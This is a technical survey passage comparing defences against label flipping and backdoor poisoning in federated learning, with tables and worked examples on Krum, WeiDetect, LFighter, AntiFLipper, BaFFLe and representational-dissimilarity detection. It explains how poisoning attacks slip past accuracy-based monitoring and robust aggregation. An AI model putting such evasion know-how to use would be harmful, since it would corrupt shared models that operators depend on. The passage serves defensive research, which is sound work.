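Inventors of defences usually test them against a few attacks of their own choosing. Zhang and colleagues compared 17 defences under common conditions, running 15 attacks against each. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, two versions of federated training, and both even and uneven data, which makes 2,040 combinations. Seven of the attacks were targeted. One was label flipping, and the others were mainly backdoors.

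The results below are for the version of training closest to FedAvg, with four malicious clients out of 20. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer regard 20% as about the most an operator should expect, since exceeding it in a system like Gboard would require an attacker to compromise a huge number of devices. Clients made five passes over their data per round, and malicious ones poisoned about a third of each batch. The first four columns show the ASR, averaged over the seven targeted attacks, and the last two show overall accuracy. All figures are percentages.

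| Rule | ASR, MNIST, IID | ASR, MNIST, non-IID | ASR, CIFAR-10, IID | ASR, CIFAR-10, non-IID | Accuracy, CIFAR-10, IID | Accuracy, CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90.9 | 75.7 | 41.6 | 55.8 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Krum | 20.0 | 45.8 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 75.0 | 55.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 19.0 | 54.6 | 8.3 | 8.2 | 74.4 | 71.9 |
| Median | 59.4 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 76.1 | 74.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.7 | 60.7 | 54.0 | 61.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 |
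| Norm clipping | 91.0 | 68.3 | 53.2 | 58.3 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| Auror | 19.1 | 68.4 | 17.9 | 56.7 | 75.5 | 74.2 |
| FLAME | 6.3 | 40.3 | 21.4 | 20.3 | 76.0 | 68.9 |

Median, trimmed mean and norm clipping left the ASR at about half or more in every column. (On CIFAR-10 with even data, they look worse than the plain mean, perhaps because some attacks disrupted training under the mean so badly that the backdoor failed too. The mean's low accuracy suggests this.) Krum, Multi-Krum, Auror and FLAME did much better as long as clients had similar data.

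With uneven data, that advantage shrank. On MNIST, Auror's ASR was 72 points below the mean's with even data but only 7 points below with uneven data, and FLAME's lead fell from 85 points to 35. On CIFAR-10, Krum still blocked most attacks, but accuracy dropped from 75.0% to 55.2%. Krum keeps one client's update in each round and discards the other 19, and when data are uneven, one client's update is a poor substitute for the rest.

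Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence is available for non-IID data. Multi-Krum was an exception on CIFAR-10, with an ASR of 8.2% and an accuracy of 71.9%, but this result may not hold in other settings. In the benchmark's other training method, where clients send an update after a single step, uneven data cut Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.7% to 52.0%.

The averages also reflect backdoors more than label flipping. Across all defences and settings, label flipping had a mean ASR of 26.6% on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.3% and 74.2% for the simplest backdoor. A malicious minority also achieved more with a backdoor than with flipped labels on the sketch classifier.

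In another test on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients from 5 to 24 out of 50. The ASR of three strong backdoor attacks rose by roughly 4% to 37%. Overall accuracy stayed almost unchanged, so an operator watching only accuracy would not have noticed the increase in malicious clients.

The faster defences, including Krum and the median, took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging on a small digit network, and Auror took 194 times as long. Averaging is so quick that the smaller slowdowns are probably acceptable. DeepSight, a defence that also tests each client's model on thousands of random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long.

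### Checks when the server sees only the sum

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that all these rules compare. The server can still discard a whole round if the new global model's accuracy has dropped, but this check would not have caught the misclassified sandal.

Cryptography can restore some of the checks. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs as a complement to secure aggregation. With such a proof, a client can show the server that its hidden update stays below a size limit, or that it carried out a training step correctly, without revealing anything else about the update.

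Size limits are the most common choice. *PINE* (2023), which presents a protocol for verifying that updates stay within such limits, explains that many attacks rely on enlarged updates, as the attack on the sandal did. Proving that an update is within the limit can require clients to upload much more data. In *RoFL* (2021), a client with a model of 262,000 parameters had to upload 75 MB, 72 times as much as without protection. If the upload grows in proportion to the model, a client training ResNet18 would upload about 3 GB per round.

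Limiting the size of the whole update does little against label flipping, because flipped labels leave that size almost unchanged. *zPROBE* (2022) checks each parameter instead. The server divides the clients into random groups and sees only each group's mean update. It uses the median of these means to set an allowed range for each parameter, and every client must prove that its own update lies within these ranges. In principle, this could expose a change confined to the output layer. But averaging hides differences between clients, so with non-IID data many honest clients' updates may lie far from the group means. The server must then either widen the ranges or exclude those clients.

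Requiring clients to prove that they trained correctly does not solve the problem either. Peng and colleagues define label poisoning as an attack in which clients follow the training procedure exactly and only their labels are wrong, so such a client could honestly prove every step.

Checking what the update does to the model avoids this difficulty. *SLVR* (2025) runs two checks much like those of Bhagoji and colleagues under secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can read. The first check compares the size of each update with a multiple of the median size. The second applies the update and measures how accuracy changes on validation data held by other clients, so the server needs no test set of its own. The second check still measures overall accuracy, so separate scores for each class would reveal a flipped class better, provided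 enough clients hold correctly labelled examples of it.

*SecureDyn-FL* (Soomro, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) audits encrypted updates for signs of poisoning. It measures how far each update lies from the usual pattern, allowing for how much each value normally varies and how the values vary together. The paper reports up to 99.01% accuracy for a model that detects attacks on household devices, and its tests included federations in which up to half the clients were malicious. However, it assumes that malicious clients neither cooperate nor adapt to the audit, and attacks that adapted defeated both of Bhagoji and colleagues' checks.

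## Intrusion detectors and label-flipping defences: watching each class

A network intrusion detector sorts connections into normal traffic and types of attack. Organisations can train a better detector together, because each sees only some attacks, but their traffic records are often too sensitive to share. If malicious clients label one type of attack as normal, the shared detector may learn to let that attack through.

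Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because attacks are usually rare. If a test set has 9,000 normal connections and 200 from each of five attack types, a drop in recall from 95% to zero for one attack type lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points. Soomro and colleagues' detector has an accuracy of 99.01%, but it could in principle miss every instance of an attack that makes up 0.9% of the test traffic. Recall for each attack type shows the harm directly, but measuring it requires labelled examples or some substitute for them.

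### WeiDetect: ranking the clients' models

Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues (2025), in *WeiDetect*, proposed a defence in which the server tests every client's model on its own labelled traffic, the auxiliary set. In each round, the server

1. collects the clients' trained models,
2. runs each model on the auxiliary set and computes its F1 score,
3. fits a Weibull distribution to the scores,
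4. calculates where each score lies in the fitted distribution, and
5. averages the T models with the highest positions and discards the others.

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. For a single class it is TP/(TP + ½(FP + FN)), where TP counts the correct detections, FP the false alarms and FN the misses. The Weibull distribution is a flexible curve with a scale λ and a shape β. The position of a score v is the share of the fitted distribution at or below it:

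F(v) = 1 − exp(−(v/λ)^β)

Take four clients with F1 scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.70. The best fit has λ = 0.867 and β = 16.4:

| Client | F1 | Position in the fitted distribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.03 |

With T = 3, the server drops client D. It would have dropped D without the Weibull fit too, because a higher F1 always gives a higher position. The fit would matter only if the server excluded every client below a fixed position, however many there were. Sameera K. M. and colleagues criticise Krum for requiring the number of malicious clients in advance, but choosing T requires much the same guess. A server with a fixed T also discards the same number of clients whether or not there is an attack in that round.

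Some of the discarded clients may be honest. A client that has never seen a certain attack will probably score badly on it, just like a client that has relabelled it. WeiDetect deliberately removes such "low-quality" models along with malicious ones. The two kinds looked alike halfway through training but could be told apart by the final rounds. But if the server excludes the only client that has seen a new attack, the shared detector never learns to recognise it.

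The auxiliary set may also be too easy, because it contains only samples that a model classified correctly with a probability above 0.9. A client's model could still get these right after it has started to misclassify less typical examples of the same class.

### Stable F1, lost recall

Sameera K. M. and colleagues tested WeiDetect on two public datasets. CIC-Darknet2020 has 141,530 connections in four classes, which record whether the traffic used the Tor anonymity network or a virtual private network (VPN). From CSE-CIC-IDS2018 they took about 1.35 million connections of eight attack types. They divided each dataset unevenly among 20 clients, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random class mixes. Three clients were malicious and relabelled between 10% and 50% of their samples from one class. The table shows the global model's F1 at both ends of that range, in percent:

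| Defence | IDS2018, 10% relabelled | IDS2018, 50% | Darknet2020, 10% | Darknet2020, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 93.5 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 76.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 93.8 | 92.1 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Median | 92.7 | 92.5 | 83.3 | 72.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 89.4 | 86.8 | 84.7 | 73.0 |
| FLAME | 95.2 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 72.5 |
| WeiDetect | 95.9 | 94.3 | 89.2 | 88.7 |

With Krum on IDS2018, F1 fell by 0.2 points while recall for the relabelled class fell from about 86% to 14%. An unweighted average over the eight classes would have dropped by several points, so this F1 is evidently weighted by class size. Even if the relabelled class were the smallest, with 0.7% of the connections, such a loss should have lowered the weighted F1 by about half a point. Gains in other classes or random variation probably explain why it fell by less.

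FLAME and WeiDetect had almost the same F1 on IDS2018, but FLAME's recall for the relabelled class was at least 11 points lower than WeiDetect's, which stayed above 91%. FLAME's F1 never fell below 94.2%, which was also the score of FedAvg without an attack.

On Darknet2020 the damage did show in F1. With half the samples relabelled, every defence except WeiDetect had a recall of zero for the affected class, and F1 fell by 11 to 16 points. VPN and non-VPN traffic each make up 16% to 17% of that dataset, so losing a recall of about 80% in one of them lowers F1 by roughly 13 points. The attacks were similar, so whether they showed in the overall score depended largely on the size of the class.

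These losses are surprisingly large. Three clients out of 20 would hold 15% of a class on average, so relabelling half of their share affects 7.5% of it. Tolpegin and colleagues' classifier lost only 8 points of recall at a similar share. Perhaps the malicious clients here happened to hold much of the class, as three clients did with the circles in the sketch experiment.

WeiDetect kept recall at 73% on Darknet2020, but its F1 score can also fail to reflect damage to individual classes. When malicious clients relabelled three classes of IDS2018, recall for those classes fell to about 75%, while F1 stayed at 94.6% or higher.

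WeiDetect also ranks clients by overall F1. Testing each client's model separately helps, because a malicious client's model usually misses more of the targeted class than the average of all models does. But missing a very rare attack still lowers a model's weighted F1 by less than a point, and honest clients with uneven data may differ by more than that. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) ranks clients by their models' average loss on trusted data, which dilutes a single class in the same way. In its tests, malicious clients changed the labels of every class and all clients drew their data from the same distribution, so the tests avoid this problem. In both methods, the server could use the same labelled data to score each class separately.

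Neither dataset includes the most harmful case, in which attacks are relabelled as normal traffic. Darknet2020 has no attack labels, and the part of IDS2018 that the team used has no normal traffic. The malicious clients swapped the labels of classes that the detector already confused most often. A detector that mistakes one denial-of-service attack for another still raises an alarm, so the loss of recall in these tests would do less harm than the same loss from mistaking attacks for normal traffic.

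On IDS2018, WeiDetect outperformed the other defences only when it used at least 90% of the auxiliary set. On Darknet2020, using the whole set instead of a tenth of it raised computing time from 106 to 552 seconds in one test.

### How many samples a recall check needs

Suppose a detector normally recognises 95% of each class. The operator wants a 90% chance of noticing if recall for any class falls to 85%, and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm each time all the classes are checked. As with per-class FID, each of the C classes can have a false-alarm rate of 0.01/C.

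The number of misses in a class follows a binomial distribution, which gives these requirements:

| | 10 classes | 62 classes |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate per class | 0.1% | 0.016% |
| Test samples per class | 155 | 185 |
| Misses that trigger an alarm | 18 | 22 |
| Samples in total | 1,550 | 11,470 |
| Samples needed if the operator watches only overall accuracy | 6,600 | 240,000 |

With ten classes, the operator expects about 8 misses in 155 samples at normal recall and 23 after the drop, so an alarm set at 18 misses separates the two fairly well. Going from 10 to 62 classes adds only 30 samples per class. Overall accuracy would fall by 1 point with 10 classes but by only 0.16 points with 62, which is why the figures in the last row grow so quickly.

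The table assumes that the operator knows the normal recall exactly. If the operator has to estimate it from a separate test set of the same size, the requirement rises to about 340 samples per class for 10 classes and 425 for 62 classes. The false-alarm rate is for a single check. Over 100 rounds with fresh samples each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%, so the operator should repeat the test on new samples before excluding anyone.

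Rare attacks are the hardest to monitor. If an attack makes up 0.1% of traffic, someone would have to label about 155,000 random connections to find 155 examples. With only 20 examples, the operator would have to wait for six misses before raising an alarm to keep the same false-alarm rate, and would notice a drop to 85% recall only 7% of the time. A test set this small is enough to detect a total loss of recall or the collapses in the WeiDetect experiments, but it would usually miss a moderate decline.

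### Reading the output layer one class at a time

A server without labelled data can look for flipped labels in the clients' updates. A wrong label pushes the output layer's rows of weights for the source and target classes in the opposite direction from a correct label. When Jebreel and colleagues relabelled one client's cats as dogs, those two rows of its update became 2.8 times as large and turned by 115 degrees. The rows for the other classes turned by 18 degrees.

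Tolpegin and colleagues used this signal in 2020. Their server collects the row for a suspected source class from every update over many rounds. It then plots each row as a point in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the rows differ most. If the operator doesn't know the source class, the server repeats this for every class. Pooling the rounds matters because a single malicious client appears in only about 19 of 190 rounds when the server selects five of 50 clients per round.

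The plots showed separate clusters for honest and malicious clients when 2% to 20% of clients were malicious. However, someone still has to decide by eye whether a plot contains two clusters. Tolpegin and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and all their clients had similar data.

The defence of Jebreel and colleagues, which they later published as LFighter, makes that decision automatically:

1. For each class, the server adds up the sizes of that class's row across all clients. It treats the two classes with the largest totals as the likely source and target.
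2. It sorts the clients into two clusters by their rows for these two classes.
3. It scores each cluster by how much its members' directions differ, multiplied by the cluster's share of the clients.
4. It discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the remaining models.

To measure how much directions differ within a cluster, the server finds the largest angle between each client and any other member, then averages these angles. Suppose one cluster has 14 clients and an average of 80 degrees, and the other has six clients and an average of 40 degrees. Multiplying each average by the cluster's share of clients gives scores of 0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.3 × 40 = 12, so the server discards the six clients in the lower-scoring cluster. Malicious clients tend to form the tighter cluster because they all make the same change.

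Choosing the two rows first matters when there are many classes. Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer warn that the rows of unaffected classes can hide an attack even when the server examines only the last layer.

The algorithm always splits the clients in two and discards one group, whether or not anyone is malicious. Honest clients with similar data can also form a small, tight cluster. If three companies face an attack that the others have never seen, their updates may resemble one another, and the server may discard them.

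In the extreme case where every client has only one class, Jebreel and colleagues use a different procedure that can form any number of clusters. In one test, ten of 100 clients held handwritten 7s, and four of the ten relabelled theirs as 1s. Those four formed a cluster close to the honest clients with 1s. The server compares clusters that strengthen the same class and discards the smaller one, which works as long as the malicious clients are outnumbered. It also discards every client that belongs to no cluster, so it would exclude the only honest holder of a rare class.

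Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AntiFLipper*, later compared both methods with their own defence. In their tests 40% of the clients were malicious, and these clients swapped the labels of all ten classes in pairs. The table gives overall accuracy in percent, averaged over all training rounds:

| Method | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
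| FedAvg | 51.9 | 54.0 | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| Tolpegin and colleagues | 97.5 | 96.8 | 70.3 | 53.6 |
| LFighter | 97.5 | 96.8 | 70.0 | 64.6 |
| AntiFLipper | 97.1 | 96.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |

In tests on photographs with uneven data, Tolpegin and colleagues' method did little better than plain averaging, and LFighter lost about 5 points. The attack affected every class, so the results are weak evidence of how either method handles a single flipped class. Neither method works under ordinary secure aggregation.

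### Letting the clients test the model

*BaFFLe* (Marson, Möllering and Karame, 2020) uses clients' labelled data, which the server lacks, to check the model as well as to train it. Clients test the updated global model on their own samples, look for suspicious changes in its errors for each class compared with earlier global models, and tell the server whether the update seems genuine. On CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, this method detected backdoor attacks with 100% accuracy and a false-positive rate below 5%. If the server rejects an honest round by mistake, it loses only that round of training.

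Because the clients judge the combined model, the server doesn't need their separate updates. An honest client that lacks a class can't judge it, but attracts no suspicion as a result. The method's weakness is small samples, since a client with 20 examples of an attack can notice a collapse in recall but rarely a 10-point drop. Successive models may also differ little during a slow decline, so clients should compare the new model with a much older one as well. Malicious clients can give false feedback, so the server can't rely on any single client's answer.

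AntiFLipper asks each client for only one number, the global model's accuracy on the client's own labels. A model trained mostly on correct labels will do badly on a malicious client's relabelled samples. The server turns the reports into trust scores:

1. Each of N clients starts with a trust of 1/N.
2. In every round, the server compares each client's accuracy with the average. It subtracts 0.1 × (difference)² from the trust of clients below the average and adds the same expression for clients above it.
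3. It rescales the scores so that they add up to 1, and uses them as weights when it averages the models.
4. From the third round on, it counts how often a client's trust is below 0.0005, and excludes the client after six such rounds.

In Rahman and colleagues' tests, the server found every malicious client by round 18 and excluded no honest ones. Testing the model added about 11% to a client's computation, or 1% if the client used a tenth of its data. Aggregation took about 3 milliseconds on MNIST, compared with 120 milliseconds for LFighter.

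These clients had relabelled everything. If a client relabels only one class, its accuracy falls by at most that class's share of its data, so the signal is diluted just as overall accuracy is. Squaring the difference then makes a small signal much smaller. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious, every client has equal numbers of each class, and the global model classifies 90% of every class correctly throughout:

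| Classes relabelled | Accuracy a malicious client reports | Rounds until its trust falls below 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| All | Under 10% | 1 |
| One of 10 | 81% | About 35 |
| One of 62 | 88.5% | About 1,350 |

Rahman and colleagues trained for 100 or 200 rounds, too few for the server to exclude the clients in the last row. Honest clients with harder data could also easily be 1.5 points below the average, and the server cannot tell them apart from these malicious clients. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that an honest client with persistently unusual data can be excluded.

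Dilution is weaker if most of a malicious client's data belong to the relabelled class. If 60% did, the client would report an accuracy of about 36% and would soon no longer be trusted. In intrusion detection, however, an attack is usually a small part of any client's traffic.

Asking clients for accuracy per class would help in some cases. A relabelled sample is counted under the target class, so if a client has equal numbers of cats and dogs and labels them all dogs, the accuracy it reports for "dog" falls by about half. But if a client has 9,000 normal connections and labels 200 attacks as normal, a model that recognises 99% of the normal connections and all the attacks still scores about 97% on "normal". The large number of normal connections again dilutes the relabelled attacks. The server or honest clients can avoid this problem by measuring accuracy on correctly labelled attacks.

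AntiFLipper also depends on devices reporting their accuracy truthfully. Rahman and colleagues assume that protected software on each device measures the accuracy and sends it unchanged, and they say the method cannot detect a false report. This is a strong assumption for devices that malicious clients control.

### What class-level scores reveal about clients

Scores for each class can expose what data a client has. In intrusion detection, that might show which attacks a company has suffered.

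The risk exists even if clients report nothing. *Whispers of Data* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studies a server that tests each client's model on public data and records its accuracy for every class, much as a careful monitor would. The server also trains simulated clients with known class mixes, fits a second model to predict the mix from the pattern of accuracies over time, and then applies that model to real clients. On MNIST with uneven data, the errors in the estimated class shares added up to 0.08 over the ten classes, or an average of 0.8 percentage points per class.

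Clients can protect themselves by adding random noise to their models before sending them, but stronger protection came with much lower accuracy. With moderate noise, the total error in the estimated shares was 0.15 and the client's model was 86% accurate. With much stronger noise, the error rose to 0.26 but accuracy fell to 50%.

Secure aggregation is a better option for client reports. Each client could count its samples and correct answers for every class and send only masked counts, and the server could use the sums to calculate recall over all clients. Ten clients with 20 examples each would supply 200, enough for the check with 62 classes. But the server could no longer spot an implausible report from a single client, so it would need proof that each count lies within a set limit.

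Adding noise to the reports themselves works for overall accuracy but much less well for single classes. Rahman and colleagues point out that changing one of m samples changes the accuracy by at most 1/m, so smaller samples need more noise for the same protection. At a common privacy setting (ε = 1 for each report), the noise has a standard deviation of √2/m. That is 0.3 percentage points for 500 samples and 7 points for a class with 20, which is large compared with the 10-point drop in recall that the operator wants to detect. Repeated reports weaken the protection, so clients that report every round must add more noise or accept weaker privacy.

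## Image models whose ordinary predictions stay correct: comparing internal responses

Per-class recall can reveal flipped labels, but it can't reveal an attack if the model still classifies ordinary images of every class correctly. The backdoor in the sketch classifier was nearly invisible to this measure because it lowered accuracy on sketches without the pattern by only half a point. To detect such a change, an operator has to find the rare inputs that the model handles differently, or examine more of its response to ordinary inputs than whether the classification is correct.

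### Same labels, different heatmaps

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2025) changed which parts of an image a model responded to while keeping its answers nearly the same. Malicious clients altered the colours of their training images so that objects stood out less from the background, but kept the correct labels. The images came from CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, a set of 28,000 animal photographs, and about 3,000 outdoor photographs for fire detection.

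The change showed in saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of an image that contributed most to the prediction. Riya and colleagues mainly used a method called Grad-CAM. It starts from the network's feature maps, coarse grids of numbers that each record where in the image some feature appears, and works in three steps:

1. It gives each feature map a weight, which is how strongly the predicted class's score would rise if the values in that map rose.
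2. It multiplies the maps by their weights and adds them up.
3. It sets negative values to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a network has one map for wheels, with a weight of 2, and one for grass, with a weight of 0.1. The heatmap of a car on a lawn is brightest at the wheels. If training changes the weights to 0.5 for wheels and 1 for grass, the grass becomes brightest, though the prediction may still be "car".

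Riya and colleagues compared heatmaps in two main ways. Peak overlap is the share of the brightest pixels that two heatmaps have in common. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two maps a and b through their averages μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab:

SSIM(a, b) = (2μ_aμ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂))

The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. If two maps have the same average and variance, SSIM is close to the correlation between them, so maps with unrelated bright areas score about 0.

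These are the results for CIFAR-10:

| Malicious clients | Prediction agreement, round 50 | SSIM, round 20 | SSIM, round 50 | Peak overlap, round 20 | Peak overlap, round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 98.7% | 0.745 | 0.630 | 72.4% | 66.3% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 0.611 | 0.389 | 58.1% | 41.2% |
| 50% | 98.6% | 0.552 | 0.317 | 50.7% | 35.5% |

With half the clients malicious, peak overlap fell to 35.5%, while predictions agreed 98.6% of the time. This drop is larger than the reduction "by up to 35%" given in the paper's abstract. On the other three datasets, agreement after 50 rounds was about 95% or higher, and peak overlap fell to roughly 40%.

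Without an attack, the CIFAR-10 model was right only 70.2% of the time, so an attacked model can agree with it closely and still often be wrong. The paper defines agreement in two ways, as agreement with a model trained without an attack and as the share of test images whose prediction stays the same after the colour change. If the 98.6% agreement is of the first kind, the attack changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points. If it is of the second kind, it is little evidence of accuracy on ordinary images, which the paper does not report separately for the attacked models.

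The table also doesn't show how much heatmaps would differ between two honest training runs. The perfect score in the top row suggests that Riya and colleagues compared the clean model's heatmaps with themselves. They describe the drift as roughly proportional to the share of malicious clients, but in round 50, more than half of the total loss in overlap occurs with just 10% of clients malicious. Some of that loss may be ordinary variation between runs. The further fall from 66% to 36% as more clients became malicious is better evidence that the poisoning had an effect.

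A user who relies only on the label loses little or nothing on images like those in the test set. The harm is to people who use heatmaps to check the model, such as an engineer who wants to know whether a fire detector responds to flames or to the colour of the sky. If the model really has come to rely on backgrounds, it might also fail in new places, but Riya and colleagues did not test this. A heatmap can also change without the model relying on different evidence. Riya and colleagues cite work by Heo and colleagues, who degraded heatmaps by manipulating a model's weights.

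Riya and colleagues suggest tracking heatmaps for a fixed set of images across rounds. This needs no labels, because Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for whatever class the model predicts, and it works under secure aggregation because it uses only the global model. However, the operator would have to know how much heatmaps change in honest training. A fall in overlap from 100% to 35.5% over 50 rounds averages only 1.3 points per round, so the operator should compare the current model with a much older one. Robust aggregation helped only partly. In one test, trimmed mean, the median and FLTrust raised peak overlap from 41% to between 58% and 59%.

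### Green cars labelled as birds

A semantic backdoor changes labels only for inputs with some natural feature. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues introduced such backdoors to federated learning in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018). In one version, the global model labels green cars as birds. The photograph needs no added pattern, so anyone who photographs a green car gets the wrong answer. An attacker can also control when the backdoor activates by choosing a feature that nobody else has, such as a special hat.

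CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 images of cars, of which 30 show green cars. A test set with 1,000 car images will have about five green ones. If the model labels all five as birds, recall for cars falls by 0.5 points and overall accuracy by 0.05 points. A recall of 90% on 1,000 car images has a standard error of 0.95 points, so the drop is about half a standard error. Even if the operator tests the old and new models on the same images, honest training could also change a few predictions.

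In some experiments, the change does not show up in ordinary test scores at all. *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023) uses another of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' triggers, cars in front of a striped background. The paper's test set contains no such cars, so recall for cars could stay the same however well the backdoor works.

In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, only the attacker trained on images with the trigger, in this case green cars. This favours the attacker, as it did with the pattern on the sketches. Under these conditions, one malicious client could raise the attack success rate (ASR) to 100% in a single round. In a real federation, some honest clients would probably have correctly labelled green cars, so the result applies best to features that honest clients rarely or never see. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and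 Bagchi, 2026) reports that natural-looking triggers such as sunglasses also achieved high ASRs under several robust aggregation rules, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

An operator could sort test images by attribute as well as class. A model that normally misclassifies 10% of green cars would get five out of five wrong only once in 100,000 times, so five pictures are enough to notice if it starts misclassifying every green car. With ten classes and 40 attributes, the operator would need 2,000 pictures, five for each of the 400 combinations, and the chance of any false alarm would be about 0.4%. Collecting them is feasible, but the attacker's feature has to be on the operator's list, and most operators probably wouldn't think to include one like striped walls behind cars.

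### Comparing how models arrange the same images

The operator need not guess the trigger if poisoning also changes how a client's model responds to ordinary images. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, built a detector on this idea. (They are a different team from the one that compared 17 defences.)

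A classifier gives each image a list of scores, one per class, and accuracy depends only on which score is highest. The detector uses the whole list. In each round, the server

1. feeds the same clean images, 100 from each class, to every client's model and records the outputs,
2. calculates, for each model, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between its outputs for every pair of images,
3. compares every two models by the Pearson distance, which is one minus the correlation between their lists of pairwise distances,
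4. gives each client a score for how isolated its model is, and excludes clients above a threshold, and
5. repeats step 4 with the remaining clients until it finds no more to exclude, then averages their models.

The distances from step 2 form a table called a representational dissimilarity matrix. With ten classes, it covers 1,000 images and 499,500 different pairs. The server uses labels only to pick the same number of images from each class.

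Here is an invented example with three classes and one image of each. Two honest models and one malicious model produce these scores for car, truck and bird:

| Image | Honest model A | Honest model B | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.80, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.75, 0.22, 0.03 | 0.70, 0.05, 0.25 |
| Truck | 0.20, 0.78, 0.02 | 0.25, 0.72, 0.03 | 0.20, 0.78, 0.02 |
| Bird | 0.03, 0.02, 0.95 | 0.04, 0.03, 0.93 | 0.20, 0.02, 0.78 |

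All three models classify every image correctly, so they have the same accuracy and the same recall for each class. The cosine distances differ:

| Pair of images | Honest model A | Honest model B | Malicious model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and truck | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Car and bird | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Truck and bird | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Honest models A and B both represent cars as closer to trucks than to birds, while the malicious model represents them as closer to birds. The Pearson distance is almost 0 between A and B but 1.06 between A and the malicious model. Using only three pairs exaggerates the contrast, but the calculation is the same for 499,500 pairs.

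The isolation score in step 4 is the local outlier factor. A client's neighbours are the nearest half of the clients still being examined, and its density is one divided by its average distance to them. The score is the neighbours' average density divided by the client's own. (The full formula also smooths out very short distances.) If honest clients are typically 0.02 from their neighbours, their density is 50 and they score about 1. A client 0.08 away from them has a density of 12.5 and scores 4, above the usual threshold of 1.5.

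Repeating the step matters when several clients are malicious, because they can be one another's neighbours and so look less isolated. Once the server excludes the most obvious one, the others have more honest neighbours and their scores rise. The server can also lower the threshold if the remaining suspects are unusually far from everyone else. It judges this by the distances between honest clients in early rounds, assuming that the attack has not yet begun.

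### How many malicious clients it found

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. They used three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10) and two text datasets (news articles from AG News and questions from Yahoo Answers). The main tests used backdoors with an artificial trigger, either a small square in images or a nonsense word in text. They compared the detector with Spectral, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Spectral flags clients whose updates it reconstructs worse than average.

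| Detector | Data | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | IID | 85% | 23.2% |
| Spectral | Non-IID | 85% | 25% |
| Representational dissimilarity | IID | 100% | 1.4% |
| Representational dissimilarity | Non-IID | 99.4% | 1.6% |

The detailed results imply that the new detector missed one malicious client in 300 chances and wrongly flagged 15 honest ones in 1,200.

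In another test, four of the ten clients attacked in every round once the attack had begun. The table gives the ASR, averaged over the five datasets:

| Defence | ASR, IID | ASR, non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| IRLS (less weight for clients with unusual parameters) | 57.0% | 61.8% |
| BaFFLe | 55.8% | 45.5% |
| Representational dissimilarity | 2.0% | 1.5% |

BaFFLe, in which clients check the global model's errors for each class, had detected backdoors perfectly in its inventors' tests, but here about half the attacks still succeeded. Zhang and colleagues explain that the image backdoors hardly changed the errors on ordinary images, so BaFFLe had little to detect. The set-up may also have put BaFFLe at a disadvantage, because the server rejected a model only if five clients voted against it, and four of the ten clients were malicious.

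The new detector took 5.6 seconds per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 57 for BaFFLe. It usually preserved accuracy, but in one test on Fashion-MNIST with uneven data and a logo as the trigger, accuracy was 81.7%, five points below FedAvg. The amount of computation also rises quickly with the number of classes. With 100 images for each of 62 classes, every matrix would have about 19 million pairs, 38 times as many as with ten classes.

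Three further tests are closer to the attacks that concern a monitor of ordinary predictions:

| Attack | Honest clients flagged, IID | Honest clients flagged, non-IID | Malicious clients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping (1s relabelled as 7s) | 0% | 2.5% | None |
| Semantic backdoor (cars relabelled as birds) | 0% | 0% | None |
| Updates constrained to resemble honest ones | 0% | 0% | None |

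The semantic backdoor used 30 images of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of striped walls. In the last row, malicious clients trained the model to misclassify ten pictures of clothing while keeping its accuracy high and the update close to the honest clients' average. Limiting this distance did not help them avoid detection, because the detector compares outputs.

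These perfect scores come from few cases. If each attack had five runs, one each with zero, one, two, three and four malicious clients, then each data setting had ten malicious clients and 40 honest ones. A detector that misses a quarter of malicious clients on average would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

### What the detector may be responding to

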